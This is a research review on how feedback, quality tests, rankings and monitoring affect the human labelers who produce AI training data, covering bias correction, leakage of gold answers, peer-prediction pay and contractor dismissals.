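The studies conflict partly because their samples are small. With eight or 11 examiners, one or two people who change a lot can determine the result. The studies also define success differently, and people can become more consistent in ranking performances without becoming equally strict. A developer who wants labelers to apply the same threshold for harm needs to measure that threshold directly.

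Many programs also combine reports with practice, discussion and lectures. *Feedback on teachers' text assessment* criticizes earlier training programs for this, because nobody could tell which part had worked. An experiment described in *Rater training* separated some of the parts. Practice alone made ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice ratings made them more accurate still. Without a group that only practices, a researcher would attribute the whole improvement to the feedback.

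*Re-training writing raters online* (Knoch, Read and von Randow, 2007) compared two kinds of training, one of them online, with 16 examiners in each group. Each examiner rated 70 pieces of writing, took the training and then rated the same pieces again. Within both groups, examiners became more similar in severity, perhaps slightly more so in the online group. But every examiner received training, so familiarity with the texts may explain part of the change.

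Feedback can also look effective because the people chosen to receive it had extreme scores. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* (2019), 82 untrained raters judged 112 recordings of spoken English. The raters' backgrounds and attitudes accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in their scores, and the strongest predictor was whether the rater was a native speaker. Brief online training sharply reduced the influence of background and attitudes, at least for a short time. However, the researchers trained a subsample of especially severe and lenient raters, whose scores would probably have become less extreme anyway.

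Experience probably matters too. Huang and Chen's beginners had no established habits, while Knoch's examiners and the physicians did. This is more encouraging for developers who train new labelers than for those who hire experts with decades of practice. But no trial gave the same report to randomly chosen beginners and experts, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

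### Teachers and referees who learned about social bias

Unlike severity, which affects everyone a person judges, social bias affects some groups more than others. People may also deny their social bias, feel ashamed of it or try hard to compensate for it.

*Revealing Stereotypes* (Alesina, Carlana and colleagues, 2024) studied Italian teachers, who gave immigrant pupils lower grades than native pupils of comparable ability. The teachers took an Implicit Association Test, which uses response times to estimate how strongly a person links immigrants with negative qualities. The researchers told some teachers their results before they assigned grades and others only afterwards. The grade gap was smaller among teachers who learned their results before grading.

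A second experiment compared these personal results with a general message about bias. The two had similar effects on average, but teachers with stronger negative stereotypes changed only when they learned their own results. This is good evidence for giving individual feedback, since a general message may not influence the people who most need it.

Teachers whose stereotypes had not affected their grading also changed how they graded. In a 2018 version of the paper, mathematics teachers with stronger stereotypes gave immigrants lower grades, but literature teachers' test results were not linked to the grades they gave. Both groups raised immigrants' grades after learning their results. The researchers warned that the message can also cause a reaction in people who had not acted on a bias.

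Price and Wolfers found that players in the National Basketball Association received up to 4 percent fewer fouls when their race matched that of the referees, and the finding became national news in May 2007. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, Pope, Price and Wolfers (2018) compared the years before and after the coverage. The bias had persisted until the coverage, but they could find none afterward. League officials told them that nobody had discussed the study with the referees or changed their training or incentives.

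The news reached all the referees at once, so there was no comparison group. They also knew that journalists and statisticians could now check their decisions, so it is hard to tell whether any change came from learning about the bias or from being watched. Still, nobody had to tell any individual referee that he was biased. A developer that finds a bias across its workforce can likewise describe it to everyone instead of accusing individuals on the basis of a few dozen labels.

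### Reminders tested with labelers

The few experiments that have tried to reduce bias among labelers mostly used reminders. In *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) asked crowd workers to decide whether statements on controversial topics were neutral or opinionated. Workers with strong views produced more biased labels, even when they were experienced. Reminding workers that their opinions could influence their answers helped reduce the bias.

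The workers had the clear task of recognizing an opinion whether or not they shared it. The same reminder would be harmful in descriptive labeling, where the developer wants to learn what people think.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect with some inoffensive words that outsiders may find offensive. In existing datasets, these tweets were labeled toxic more often than other tweets, and models trained on the datasets also labeled them toxic more often. In an experiment, the researchers told some workers that a tweet was probably in this dialect, or asked them to consider the author's likely race. These workers were significantly less likely to call the tweets offensive than workers who received neither prompt.

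This message is about the tweet rather than the labeler. It gives her context she may have lacked, at the moment she is deciding, without accusing her of prejudice. But the experiment measured only how many tweets workers called offensive. Some tweets in the dialect are abusive, and by this measure a worker who called none of them offensive would look like the greatest success. To find out whether the labels became more accurate, a developer would need people who know the dialect to judge the same tweets independently.

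### When a labeler corrects too much

Suppose a developer tests a labeler, Maya, on 200 pairs of answers for which experts have chosen the better one. The longer answer is better in 100 pairs and the shorter in the other 100. The developer then tells Maya that she favors long answers, and later tests her again on new pairs of the same kind.

| | Correct when the longer answer is better | Correct when the shorter answer is better | Accuracy | Longer answer chosen |
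|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 80% | 120 of 200 |
| After the message | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 80% | 80 of 200 |

Maya has started to reject good answers because they are long, and her accuracy hasn't changed. A developer who counts only the times she wrongly chose the longer answer would see a drop from 30 to 10 and conclude that the message worked. A reward model trained on her labels would now learn to penalize useful detail. Even a perfect adjustment would have raised her accuracy only to about 82 percent, because most of her mistakes come from difficulty judging quality rather than her preference for length.

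The message gave the direction of Maya's bias but not its size. Stating the size helps only if the estimate is good. Suppose a labeler chooses the longer answer 10 percentage points more often than she should on a short test, and only 44 percent of the variation in scores between labelers comes from real differences, with the rest due to luck. Her true bias is then probably about 4.4 points. If she corrects by the full 10, she ends up about 5.6 points off in the other direction, a larger error than if she had ignored the message. In general, when less than half of the variation is real, labelers who fully correct their measured bias will on average end up further from the standard than before.

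A developer should therefore report the smaller, adjusted estimate. The message can also include the labeler's correct choices along with her errors: "You chose the longer answer in 30 pairs where the shorter one was better. You were right to choose the longer one in 90 others." Two or three examples of each kind would help her see that choosing a longer answer is not itself a mistake.

To detect overcorrection, the developer needs hidden gold pairs in which the better answer sometimes has the favored feature and sometimes lacks it. The developer should count errors on each kind of pair before and after the message. Twenty pairs of each kind are too few, since a fall from 18 correct to 14 could easily be due to chance. Asking the labeler to explain their choices also helps. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training* recommends giving feedback to raters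 with unexpected patterns and asking them for their reasons. Maya might explain that she took the message as an instruction to prefer short answers.

### Biases to remove by design

A labeler can control a bias if she can recognize when it affects her. For example, someone who marks safety warnings as harmful can learn to stop at each warning and check the guideline. But a labeler who favors whichever answer appears first can't tell when the bias is affecting her, because the first answer just seems better to her.

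A developer can keep position bias from favoring either answer in the data by randomizing the order of the answers. Suppose a labeler picks the first of two equally good answers 62 percent of the time. If each answer comes first half the time, each wins half the comparisons (0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.5). Real differences in quality still show up in the results. Under the preference formula used for reward models, an answer that she would choose 70 percent of the time without the bias still wins about 69 percent of the time. The labeler is still biased, but she doesn't have to try to correct for it.

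Severity can also be addressed without anyone having to change their standards. Sturman and colleagues mention adjusting scores statistically and excluding examiners with extreme severity. Adjustment is usually preferable, because a strict examiner may be excellent at telling good work from bad. Having labelers choose between two answers instead of scoring each one avoids much of the problem, since the same person's strictness applies to both.

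Developers can hide some information from labelers. A labeler who doesn't know which company's model wrote an answer can't favor that company, and one who sees every answer in the same plain format can't reward decorative headings. But hiding information causes problems when that information is part of what makes an answer good. Headings may help a reader follow a long explanation, and trimming every answer to the same length would remove useful detail along with padding. Developers can't hide dialect without rewriting the text, so they have to provide context or recruit labelers who know the dialect.

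## How feedback lets labelers game the checks

Once a labeler has seen the correct answer to a gold question, it no longer reliably tests how well she labels. If the question comes up again, she can answer from memory, and so can anyone she has told. Showing labelers the correct answers improves their accuracy modestly, but it uses up the developer's test questions.

### How fast answers leak

Suppose a developer has 500 gold questions and shows each labeler the answers to 20 of them, picked at random. A labeler who keeps notes then knows 4 percent of the pool. If m labelers share their notes, the share of the pool they know between them is

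1 − (1 − k/N)^m,

where N is the size of the pool and k is the number of answers each person has seen. For 50 labelers this is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87 percent. A chat group of 50 is small for a project that employs thousands.

If a labeler knows a share q of the gold answers and gets a share a of the other gold questions right, she scores q + (1 − q)a. Someone who is 70 percent accurate and knows half the gold answers scores 85 percent. If she knows 87 percent of them, she scores 96 percent. Feedback based on that score would show almost no room for improvement.

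Adding questions to the pool helps only gradually. The developer would need a pool of about 9,500 questions to keep those 50 people from knowing more than a tenth of it. This is a worst case, since few groups would record and share every answer.

The developer can look for leaks by mixing new gold questions with old ones and comparing the scores. A labeler who scores 70 percent on new questions but knows half the old answers would score about 85 percent on old ones. With 50 questions of each kind, a 15-point gap for one labeler could be due to chance, but an average gap of that size across 50 labelers would be strong evidence of a leak if the new questions are no harder.

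### Recognizing hidden gold

Labelers can sometimes recognize hidden gold questions even though they never see the answers. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, point out that gold pools are small because experts must write the answers. Each gold question therefore reaches many workers, while an ordinary item reaches only a few. Workers who compare the questions they received can notice which ones keep coming up.

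One of their scenarios has 2,000 ordinary items, each labeled by three people, and 100 gold questions. If each worker labels 36 ordinary items and 14 gold ones, the job takes about 167 workers and each gold question appears about 23 times. The developer would need about 780 gold questions for each to appear only three times, as ordinary items do.

Checco and colleagues simulated this kind of cooperation using records from two real jobs in which workers had classified political texts. They assumed that every worker took part and answered only the questions that looked like gold. In the larger job, workers saved about half their time, while their measured accuracy fell by only 4 percent and stayed above the 70 percent cutoff. The saving would be negligible if only a tenth of the workers cooperated.

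Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In one experiment, 244 people classified customer reviews of shoes and clothes. The researchers marked the gold questions for one group, which spent more time on those questions but did not neglect the others. After the first three pages, that group answered 92 percent of the ordinary questions correctly, compared with 64 percent for people who saw no marks.

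Such a large improvement is hard to believe, because workers in an earlier pilot had averaged 90 percent on the ordinary questions without marks. The comparison group had probably done unusually badly. Still, there is no sign that workers became careless because they knew where the tests were. But they also knew that the requester had supplied the marks, and they might use a tool of their own less honestly.

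The research suggests judging a gold pool by how often each question appears as well as by how many questions the pool has. Always choosing the least-used question made almost no difference in the simulation. Keeping workers longer would help more, because every new worker must take an entrance test, which exposes more of the pool.

### Gaming without leaked answers

A labeler working alone can guess which items are tests, because tests often come at the start of a project and some have suspiciously obvious answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using a pair of answers as a test only when it is highly certain which is better. This makes the scoring fairer but may make the tests easier to spot.

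Suppose a labeler is right 90 percent of the time when she works carefully and 60 percent when she rushes. She works carefully on 80 percent of the gold questions and 10 percent of the ordinary items. She scores 84 percent on the gold questions, but only 63 percent of her ordinary labels are right. If the developer tells her which gold questions she failed, she also learns more about what they look like.

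Labelers can also tailor their work to the reviewer's preferences. If they have to write a reason for each label and the reviewer praises long explanations, they will write long ones, even if they barely read the item. The developer can guard against this by having the reviewer judge the label before reading the reason.

A labeler can also have a chatbot write both the label and the reason. The developer then measures the chatbot's errors and sends the feedback to someone who didn't make them. If many labelers use the same chatbot, their labels share its mistakes.

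Many researchers who collect written answers have seen this problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The proportion whose workers used them may be higher, since some of the others may not have looked. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

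Time pressure makes labelers more tempted to use chatbots. Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, which Longreads excerpted, describes a retail expert whose job was to write requests that an AI model couldn't handle. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots for help, then had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

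Sometimes the person who passed the tests isn't the one doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in labelers' accounts on Outlier, Prolific and similar platforms. When an account is sold, an error profile based on the seller's work is no use for judging the buyer's.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In September 2026, Cox reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. He spoke to three contractors, two of whom worked for Mercor. One said that using AI was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted using it and showed him what they said was a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor said that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

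Cox's report doesn't establish how many people lost their jobs or how many of them were innocent. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) notes that the report also doesn't prove that their work damaged OpenAI's models.

The reviewers who check for AI use look for repetitive words, very fast work, and punctuation typical of AI, such as too many em dashes. Their instructions tell them to judge the overall pattern and forbid automated detectors, which the document calls unreliable. That caution is sensible, but it leaves the decision to a reviewer's impression.

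Researchers rely on similar signs. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use mentioned an AI-like style, and 28 mentioned unusual speed. Only five used automated detectors. Seventeen rejected the suspected work, 17 blocked the worker and seven withheld payment. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that such penalties can fall on people who did nothing wrong.

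Even a fairly good reviewer will accuse many innocent people when most labelers are honest. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labelers use AI, and reviewers catch 80 percent of them but wrongly accuse 5 percent of the honest ones. They will accuse 800 people correctly and 450 wrongly, so 36 percent of the accused are innocent.

No published figure shows how often this happens to labelers, but it has happened to freelance writers. Gizmodo reported that a client accused a writer called Mark of using AI after a detector rated his article 95 percent likely to be AI-generated. Mark sent the client the document's timestamped history to show that he had written it himself, but he still lost the job, which had provided 90 percent of his income.

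In Glassdoor's *Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project* (2026), an anonymous contractor who edited text for Outlier says the company closed their account after they had received a perfect quality score. The alleged violations included lip-syncing. This is a single unverified complaint, but it suggests why giving labelers a list of charges isn't enough if nobody will discuss them.

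OpenAI's reviewers may not tell a contractor why they suspect her of using AI, since that would help people hide it. Gold answers stay secret for the same reason, so labelers can't learn from them. Secrecy about suspected AI use does more harm, because a contractor who can't answer the accusation may lose her income.

A vendor could keep its list of signs secret and still give accused labelers a fair chance to respond. It could name the suspect tasks, ask the labeler to explain her choices, and have her do a similar task under supervision. At half an hour each, this would take 625 hours for the 1,250 people accused in the example, which seems reasonable if more than a third of them are innocent.

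### Defenses and their costs

Developers still need to test labelers. Another contractor told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Gold questions would expose both habits, since someone who chooses at random between two answers is right only about half the time.

The simplest defense is to keep separate questions for teaching and testing. Labelers see the answers and explanations for the teaching questions, which never count towards their scores, but they never see the answers to the test questions. Sharing the teaching answers with each other does little harm and may help them learn.

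The developer can still tailor the teaching to each labeler. If a labeler misses hidden questions about medicine doses, the developer can send her teaching examples on the same clause of the guideline. Separate pools of teaching and test questions require more gold questions and more paid time. If she answers 20 teaching questions and 50 test questions among 1,000 items, 7 percent of her work produces no new labels. Separate pools also don't stop labelers from recognizing repeated test questions.

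New gold questions make the checks harder to game, but experts have to write them. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4 to 12.4 percent would add 54 percent to the cost of a job that pays workers the minimum wage.

Software can produce gold questions more cheaply by altering items whose answers are known. For example, it can change a date in an accurate summary and test whether labelers notice the error. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite evidence that generated gold questions allow more testing at no extra cost. But people still have to decide which changes are suitable, and the questions test only for errors that someone anticipated. Labelers may also recognize a question that differs only slightly from one they have seen.

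Another option is to have an expert check a random sample of labels after labelers submit them. Labelers can't recognize the sampled items in advance, because the developer hasn't chosen them yet. The expert should label each item before seeing the labeler's answer. This method takes expert time for every item checked, whereas one hidden gold question can test hundreds of labelers.

The developer can also delay or summarize feedback on tests. If an item has only two possible labels, telling a labeler that she got it wrong reveals the answer. A summary such as "you marked 6 of 20 harmful items safe, mostly ones about medicines" describes her mistakes without revealing which items she got wrong. But it gives her no examples to learn from, so it works best alongside teaching questions. The developer can release the test answers once it stops using those questions, but by then many labelers may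 have left.

Summaries still reveal answers if labelers can retake the same test. A labeler can change one answer at a time and see whether her score rises. On a test of 20 questions with two options each, she could work out every answer in about 20 attempts. The developer should therefore use new questions for each attempt. It should also limit the number of attempts, because some people will eventually pass by luck.

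| Attempts allowed, with new questions each time | Chance that a labeler who is 60% accurate passes | Chance that a labeler who is 80% accurate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 80% |
| 2 | 24% | 96% |
| 5 | 49% | Over 99% |

These figures are for a test of 20 questions with a pass mark of 15. Two attempts look like a reasonable compromise here, since allowing only one would turn away a fifth of the good labelers and allowing five would admit half of the weak ones. Red-teamers may need a different kind of limit, because they can earn credit by repeating an attack that has already worked.

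Developers can also look for people who work much faster on ordinary items than on gold items. Checco and colleagues warn that speed checks may flag honest people who are naturally quick or who take more care when they recognize a test.

### Paying for informative agreement

If a developer could test labelers without gold, it could use all its gold for teaching. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to make this possible by comparing a labeler's answers with other people's. The rules are designed not to reward agreement that carries no information. Paying for agreement alone would fail because everyone could earn the full amount by marking everything safe.

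Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, build on a rule that rewards a labeler when her answer matches a colleague's answer to the same item and penalizes her when it matches the colleague's answer to a randomly chosen different item. Matches between different items show how often the two would agree without looking at the content.

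Suppose half of all items are harmful, each labeler is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The bonus and the penalty are both $1.

| What two labelers do | Answers match on the same item | Answers match on different items | Average pay per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge honestly | 68% | 50% | $0.18 |
| One judges honestly, the other always says "safe" | 50% | 50% | $0 |
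| Both always say "safe" | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Both copy the same chatbot, which calls half the items harmful | 100% | 50% | $0.50 |

Honest work pays better than always saying "safe", but copying the same chatbot pays best of all.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues have the developer label the items with a chatbot as well. The rule then compares answers only between items that this chatbot labeled the same way. If both labelers copy the chatbot, their answers match on every pair of items compared, so the bonus and the penalty cancel and they earn nothing. If the chatbot is also right 80 percent of the time and makes its mistakes independently, two honest labelers still earn about 12 cents per item.

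The correction depends on the developer's chatbot giving answers similar to those of the chatbots that labelers use. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two sets of subjective labels with five language models. When the developer and the labelers used the same model, human answers had more in common with each other than copied answers did, after accounting for what the developer's chatbot already captured. But the cheats in these tests were simulated, and they either copied or guessed. Labelers who form their own judgment and then mix it with a chatbot's answer are harder to detect, and catching them may take many checks against known answers.

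*Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which people played a game together over repeated rounds. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of more than 25 payment rules, the players could see what they might earn and soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) reports that people in the experiment were truthful more often when their pay was fixed.

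That result doesn't mean the newer rules would fail, since the game paid more for coordinated lies than for honesty. But labelers who can't follow a complicated formula may ignore it or respond to what they imagine it rewards. A developer would do better to try such a rule first as a private check, with no effect on pay, and compare its scores with expert reviews.

Peer prediction also penalizes people who disagree for good reasons. Dana, the former nurse, marks some replies about painkillers as harmful when her colleagues mark them as safe. Under the bonus-and-penalty rule in the example, she would never earn the bonus on those replies and would pay the penalty about half the time, so each of these labels would cost her about 50 cents on average, even if her medical judgment was right.

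## How rankings, monitoring and the threat of losing work affect labelers

Suppose a labeler learns that she answered 74 percent of her gold questions correctly. If only she sees the score, she can use it to decide which parts of the guideline to reread. If her vendor also sees it and removes everyone below 75 percent, she loses the job. If she learns instead that she ranked 160th out of 200, she may conclude that she is bad at the work, even if nobody plans to act on the ranking.

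Several experiments have tested how rankings affect crowd workers. Evidence on monitoring comes mostly from other workplaces, and evidence on the fear of losing work comes mostly from labelers' own accounts.

### Workers who learned their rank

In *Rankings and Social Tournaments*, Barankay (2011) hired workers on Mechanical Turk to answer four questions about photographs of walls and pavements, such as whether a picture was in focus and how long the cracks in it were. They earned five cents a picture, regardless of accuracy. He then invited 284 of them by email to do more. Half of the emails, chosen at random, also included the worker's accuracy ranking on each question.

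Of the workers who got the plain invitation, 62 percent came back, compared with 42 percent of those who learned their rank. This 20-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from about 9 to 32 points. Those who came back completed an average of 19.6 pictures without rank feedback and 15.3 with it. Averaged over everyone invited, that is about 12.1 pictures per person without rank feedback and 6.4 with it, so telling workers their rank cut the amount of work almost in half.

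These figures count pictures, not correct answers, and Barankay doesn't report whether the later answers were more accurate. Workers who had just learned that they ranked low for accuracy might have slowed down to take more care, but that wouldn't explain why so many people stayed away. Some of the ranks were also questionable, because the fourth question asked workers to rate the overall quality of the picture, which is partly a matter of opinion.

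Learning their ranks did no significant harm to workers who had made the top ten on at least one question. But the estimated effect was still negative, and it was too imprecise to show that they were unaffected.

When Barankay first advertised the work as two jobs, identical except that one title promised rank feedback, 254 people chose the job without feedback and 76 chose the job with it. Some may have taken the promise as a sign of stricter checking. In a later survey, though, about three quarters of the workers who answered said they wanted to know their rank. Those who chose the job with feedback, or said they liked feedback, didn't clearly react better than the others to learning their rank.

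Barankay also describes a companion experiment in which furniture salespeople who learned their rank sold over 20 percent less. In a laboratory experiment by Charness and colleagues, however, people performed better when they knew their rank. One difference is that people in many laboratory studies can't leave, while crowd workers can quit the task.

### Prizes and leaderboards

Rank affects workers differently when money depends on it. Straub, Gimpel and colleagues (2015), in *How (not) to Incent Crowd Workers*, had people move as many on-screen sliders as they could to the midpoint in three minutes. Anyone who beat their opponent's score, which came from an earlier worker, won a dollar. Some people could watch that score rise as they worked.

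People who saw a strong or middling opponent's score were more likely to quit than those who saw no score. People who saw a weak opponent's score mostly finished, but they set about two fewer sliders, a small loss given that the middling opponent had set 47. In a further study, Straub and colleagues showed some workers an opponent of about their own ability, expecting this to produce the hardest competition. Taken together, the workers who saw a middling or closely matched opponent still did worse than those who saw none.

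Quitting was sensible for someone who was far behind, since second place paid nothing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about shame or anxiety. Setting sliders also takes effort but no judgment, so the experiment can't show how competition affects label accuracy.

Jin, Carman and Xie (2016), in *A Little Competition Never Hurt Anyone’s Relevance Assessments*, measured how accurately workers judged whether web documents were highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to a search. Some workers saw a leaderboard with anonymous names. Where the researchers tried two versions of the leaderboard, the table shows the more successful one, so leaderboards look somewhat better than they were.

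| Conditions | Accuracy without leaderboard | Accuracy with leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 45.4% | 47.9% |
| $1 bonus for the top ten | 42.6% | 46.9% |
| Bonus and test questions | 52.5% | 54.8% |
| Bonus and test questions, repeated with more workers | 51.2% | 52.9% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and Jin and colleagues concluded that a leaderboard needs a bonus to work. The table doesn't really support this. The gap was larger without a bonus (2.5 points) than in the last row (1.7 points), but the last comparison had about twice as many workers and could detect a smaller effect. The researchers also ran the last comparison because the previous one had narrowly missed significance, which makes a false positive more likely. A leaderboard may raise accuracy by a point or two, with or without a bonus.

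They also left out anyone who had judged fewer than 50 documents. If the leaderboard drove some people away early, as Barankay's emails did, those people don't appear in the results. *Beyond monetary incentives* (2019) describes contests in which workers competed to label texts. Workers produced more labels in the contests than under ordinary conditions, but the labels were of somewhat lower quality, and more workers abandoned the task.

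*Relative feedback increases disparities in effort and performance in crowdsourcing contests* (Tsvetkova, 2022) compared two ways of scoring programming contests on the platform Topcoder. When scores depended on how an entry compared with others rather than on an absolute scale, the best programmers tried harder and the weakest tried less. The study wasn't a randomized experiment, but its result helps explain the others. A rank seems to encourage people who could win something by moving up and discourage those who couldn't. In Barankay's experiment nobody could win anything, so a low rank was simply bad news. Straub's workers could see when they had no chance of winning the prize, or when they would get it without much effort.

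Having the top performers try harder and the bottom ones try less may suit a programming contest, where the client needs one excellent entry. But a labeling project uses everyone's labels. A labeler who is already 95 percent accurate can improve by at most five percentage points, while a discouraged labeler's accuracy can fall by much more.

Ranks also make small differences look large. In a group of 200 labelers whose true accuracy averages 80 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, each tested on 50 gold questions, luck alone could put a labeler of exactly average accuracy anywhere from about 14th to 186th. And if all 200 improve by the same amount, nobody's rank changes. A ranking therefore gives half the workforce disappointing news however good the labels are. It also turns labelers' attention from the task to themselves, which Kluger and DeNisi's theory predicts will do harm.

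### Monitoring, stress and performance

Vendors track labelers' speed as well as their accuracy. A woman who rates material for Google through the staffing firm Digitive told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she feels "like a factory worker for knowledge." She said she has five minutes per task and that managers watch her times closely.

Research gives employers little reason to expect that electronic monitoring, the use of software or devices to record what workers do, will improve work. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 63 studies. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, which means that if half of a workforce is monitored, the average monitored worker feels more stressed than about 59 percent of unmonitored workers. The correlation with performance was −0.01, with a 95 percent interval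 of −0.06 to 0.03, so any average benefit is probably very small. Monitored workers also reported slightly more behavior that hurts their employer, such as deliberately doing less than they could.

The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it didn't, which seems to count against feedback. Siegel and colleagues call this finding tentative because few studies were available. The settings also differed. All 11 groups without feedback took part in laboratory studies, while three of the four groups with feedback were in real workplaces. Across all the studies, monitoring had no correlation with stress in laboratories and a correlation of 0.16 in workplaces. A student who puts wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, as in one of the laboratory studies, has no job to lose. The apparent effect of feedback may largely be due to workers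 in real workplaces having jobs to lose.

It is hard to tell from the workplace studies whether monitoring itself causes the stress. They mostly compare workers who are monitored more with workers who are monitored less, and employers who monitor closely often do other stressful things too. *Making call center jobs better*, which reports on a survey of 2,100 US call-center workers, describes workplaces that combine heavy monitoring with tightly controlled breaks and intense pressure to perform.

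How employers monitor workers also seems to matter. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that workers had more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025), which surveyed 223 employees in China at two points in time, linked monitoring to better performance, partly through employees' greater confidence in their own ability. This held whether the monitoring was meant to develop employees' skills or to prevent misconduct. But the study didn't assign anyone to be monitored, so the link may have other causes.

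### Unclear metrics and sudden suspensions

Labelers often don't know what they have to achieve to keep their work. In a survey of US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, only 14 percent said their employer had made the metrics for remaining in good standing completely clear. Half found them somewhat unclear and 36 percent very unclear. For 45 percent of the workers, this was their only job.

Some targets are demanding as well as vague. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described getting almost no training and having to reach 97 percent accuracy, which allows one mistake on a test of 50 questions. A labeler whose true accuracy is exactly 97 percent would fail such a test about 44 percent of the time.

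Time limits add to the pressure. Sixty-nine percent of the respondents had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short for accurate work. A labeler who is told about her mistakes under these conditions may be unable to act on the feedback without missing her time target.

Thirty-one percent had been suspended, and 88 percent of those received no pay while suspended. One former Outlier worker logged in to find the account suspended for breaking "community guidelines". The support team sent what looked like a template. The worker wrote to a manager to say goodbye, and the manager got the suspension lifted three months after it began. This made the worker suspect that an automated system had flagged the account for no good reason. Krista Pawloski, the Mechanical Turk worker, said that platforms withhold explanations to stop scammers. "We deserve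 to be told why we are losing our livelihood," she said.

People compare themselves with colleagues even when scores are withheld. Another Digitive contractor described working through a period of layoffs without knowing colleagues' times. "So are you in the middle of the pack?" the worker asked. "Are you leading the pack?" Some colleagues pushed themselves until they burned out. A clear statement of what counts as good enough might have helped this worker more than a ranking or no scores at all.

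### Discontent is not a measure of anxiety

These accounts show that many labelers are unhappy with how employers judge them. They don't show how much anxiety labelers feel or how much of it comes from feedback. The union's open call for respondents probably attracted people with complaints. Some labelers also had other reasons for distress, such as a Telus worker who described the toll of watching videos of people dying.

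The experiments on rank instead recorded whether people came back, how much work they did and how accurate they were. A worker who leaves after a low ranking may feel humiliated, or she may calmly decide that her time is worth more elsewhere, a possibility Barankay mentions.

To measure anxiety, a developer could give a random half of its labelers individual error reports and ask all of them to fill in an established anxiety questionnaire before and after. None of the studies of crowd workers and data workers above did this. The developer would need about 325 labelers in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as big as the average link between monitoring and stress. It should also count the labelers who leave, since those who found the reports hardest to bear may quit before the second questionnaire.

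### Which protections are likely to help

Private messages spare labelers public embarrassment, but a ranking can still do harm. Barankay's workers learned their ranks by individual email. Public praise may motivate people. He cites an experiment in which students hired to enter data did 12 percent better when the best performer would receive a public, symbolic award. This supports honoring good work in public, but not publishing the names of people who did badly. Privacy also does little to protect labelers if the manager who assigns work receives the same report, so the message should say who else can see the score.

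Comparing labelers with a written standard is probably safer than comparing them with colleagues. A labeler can see from a standard whether her work is acceptable, and everyone can meet it. The closest thing to a direct test is the Topcoder study, in which weaker programmers tried less when their scores depended on other people's. But a standard can also be stressful when it is used as a target. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.25 between monitoring and job satisfaction where workers had performance targets and −0.08 where they had none, although only two groups of workers had targets. A developer could reduce the risk by using the standard first to choose teaching examples and only later to make decisions about work.

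New labelers make the most mistakes, and a practice period without penalties makes it easier for them to admit confusion because they won't be removed for it. No experiment described so far compares practice with and without penalties, so the case for penalty-free practice rests on reasoning. Removing the penalty isn't enough by itself, since the ranking in Barankay's experiment drove people away even though accuracy had no effect on pay. Practice time should also be paid. In the union's survey, 26 percent of workers received no pay for training, and 53 percent received none for the tests they took to qualify for jobs.

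Labelers should know how uncertain their scores are. Suppose the worker with the 97 percent target gets 47 of 50 questions right. The vendor could write, "You scored 94 percent, below our target of 97. Someone who meets the target would score this low about one time in five, so we will check another 50 answers before we decide anything." This is more accurate than a warning, and she knows what will happen next. We don't know whether it would also make her less anxious, and some people may find waiting for a second test harder than hearing a clear verdict.

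Some evidence from call centers, where software now scores many conversations, supports **letting workers appeal to a person**. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers in UK call centers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives at eight of them. In telecoms and finance, 81.3 percent of workers had all their calls recorded, usually by systems that also analyze emotional tone. Some workers' scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived, and representatives said that the scores could change variable pay by up to 40 percent.

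Workers seemed less negative about the software in call centers where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Pannini and Benassi give no figures for this difference, and those call centers may treat their workers better in other ways. The study measured workers' feelings about the software, not their anxiety. Still, the finding makes sense, because a worker who can get a mistake corrected has less to fear from it.

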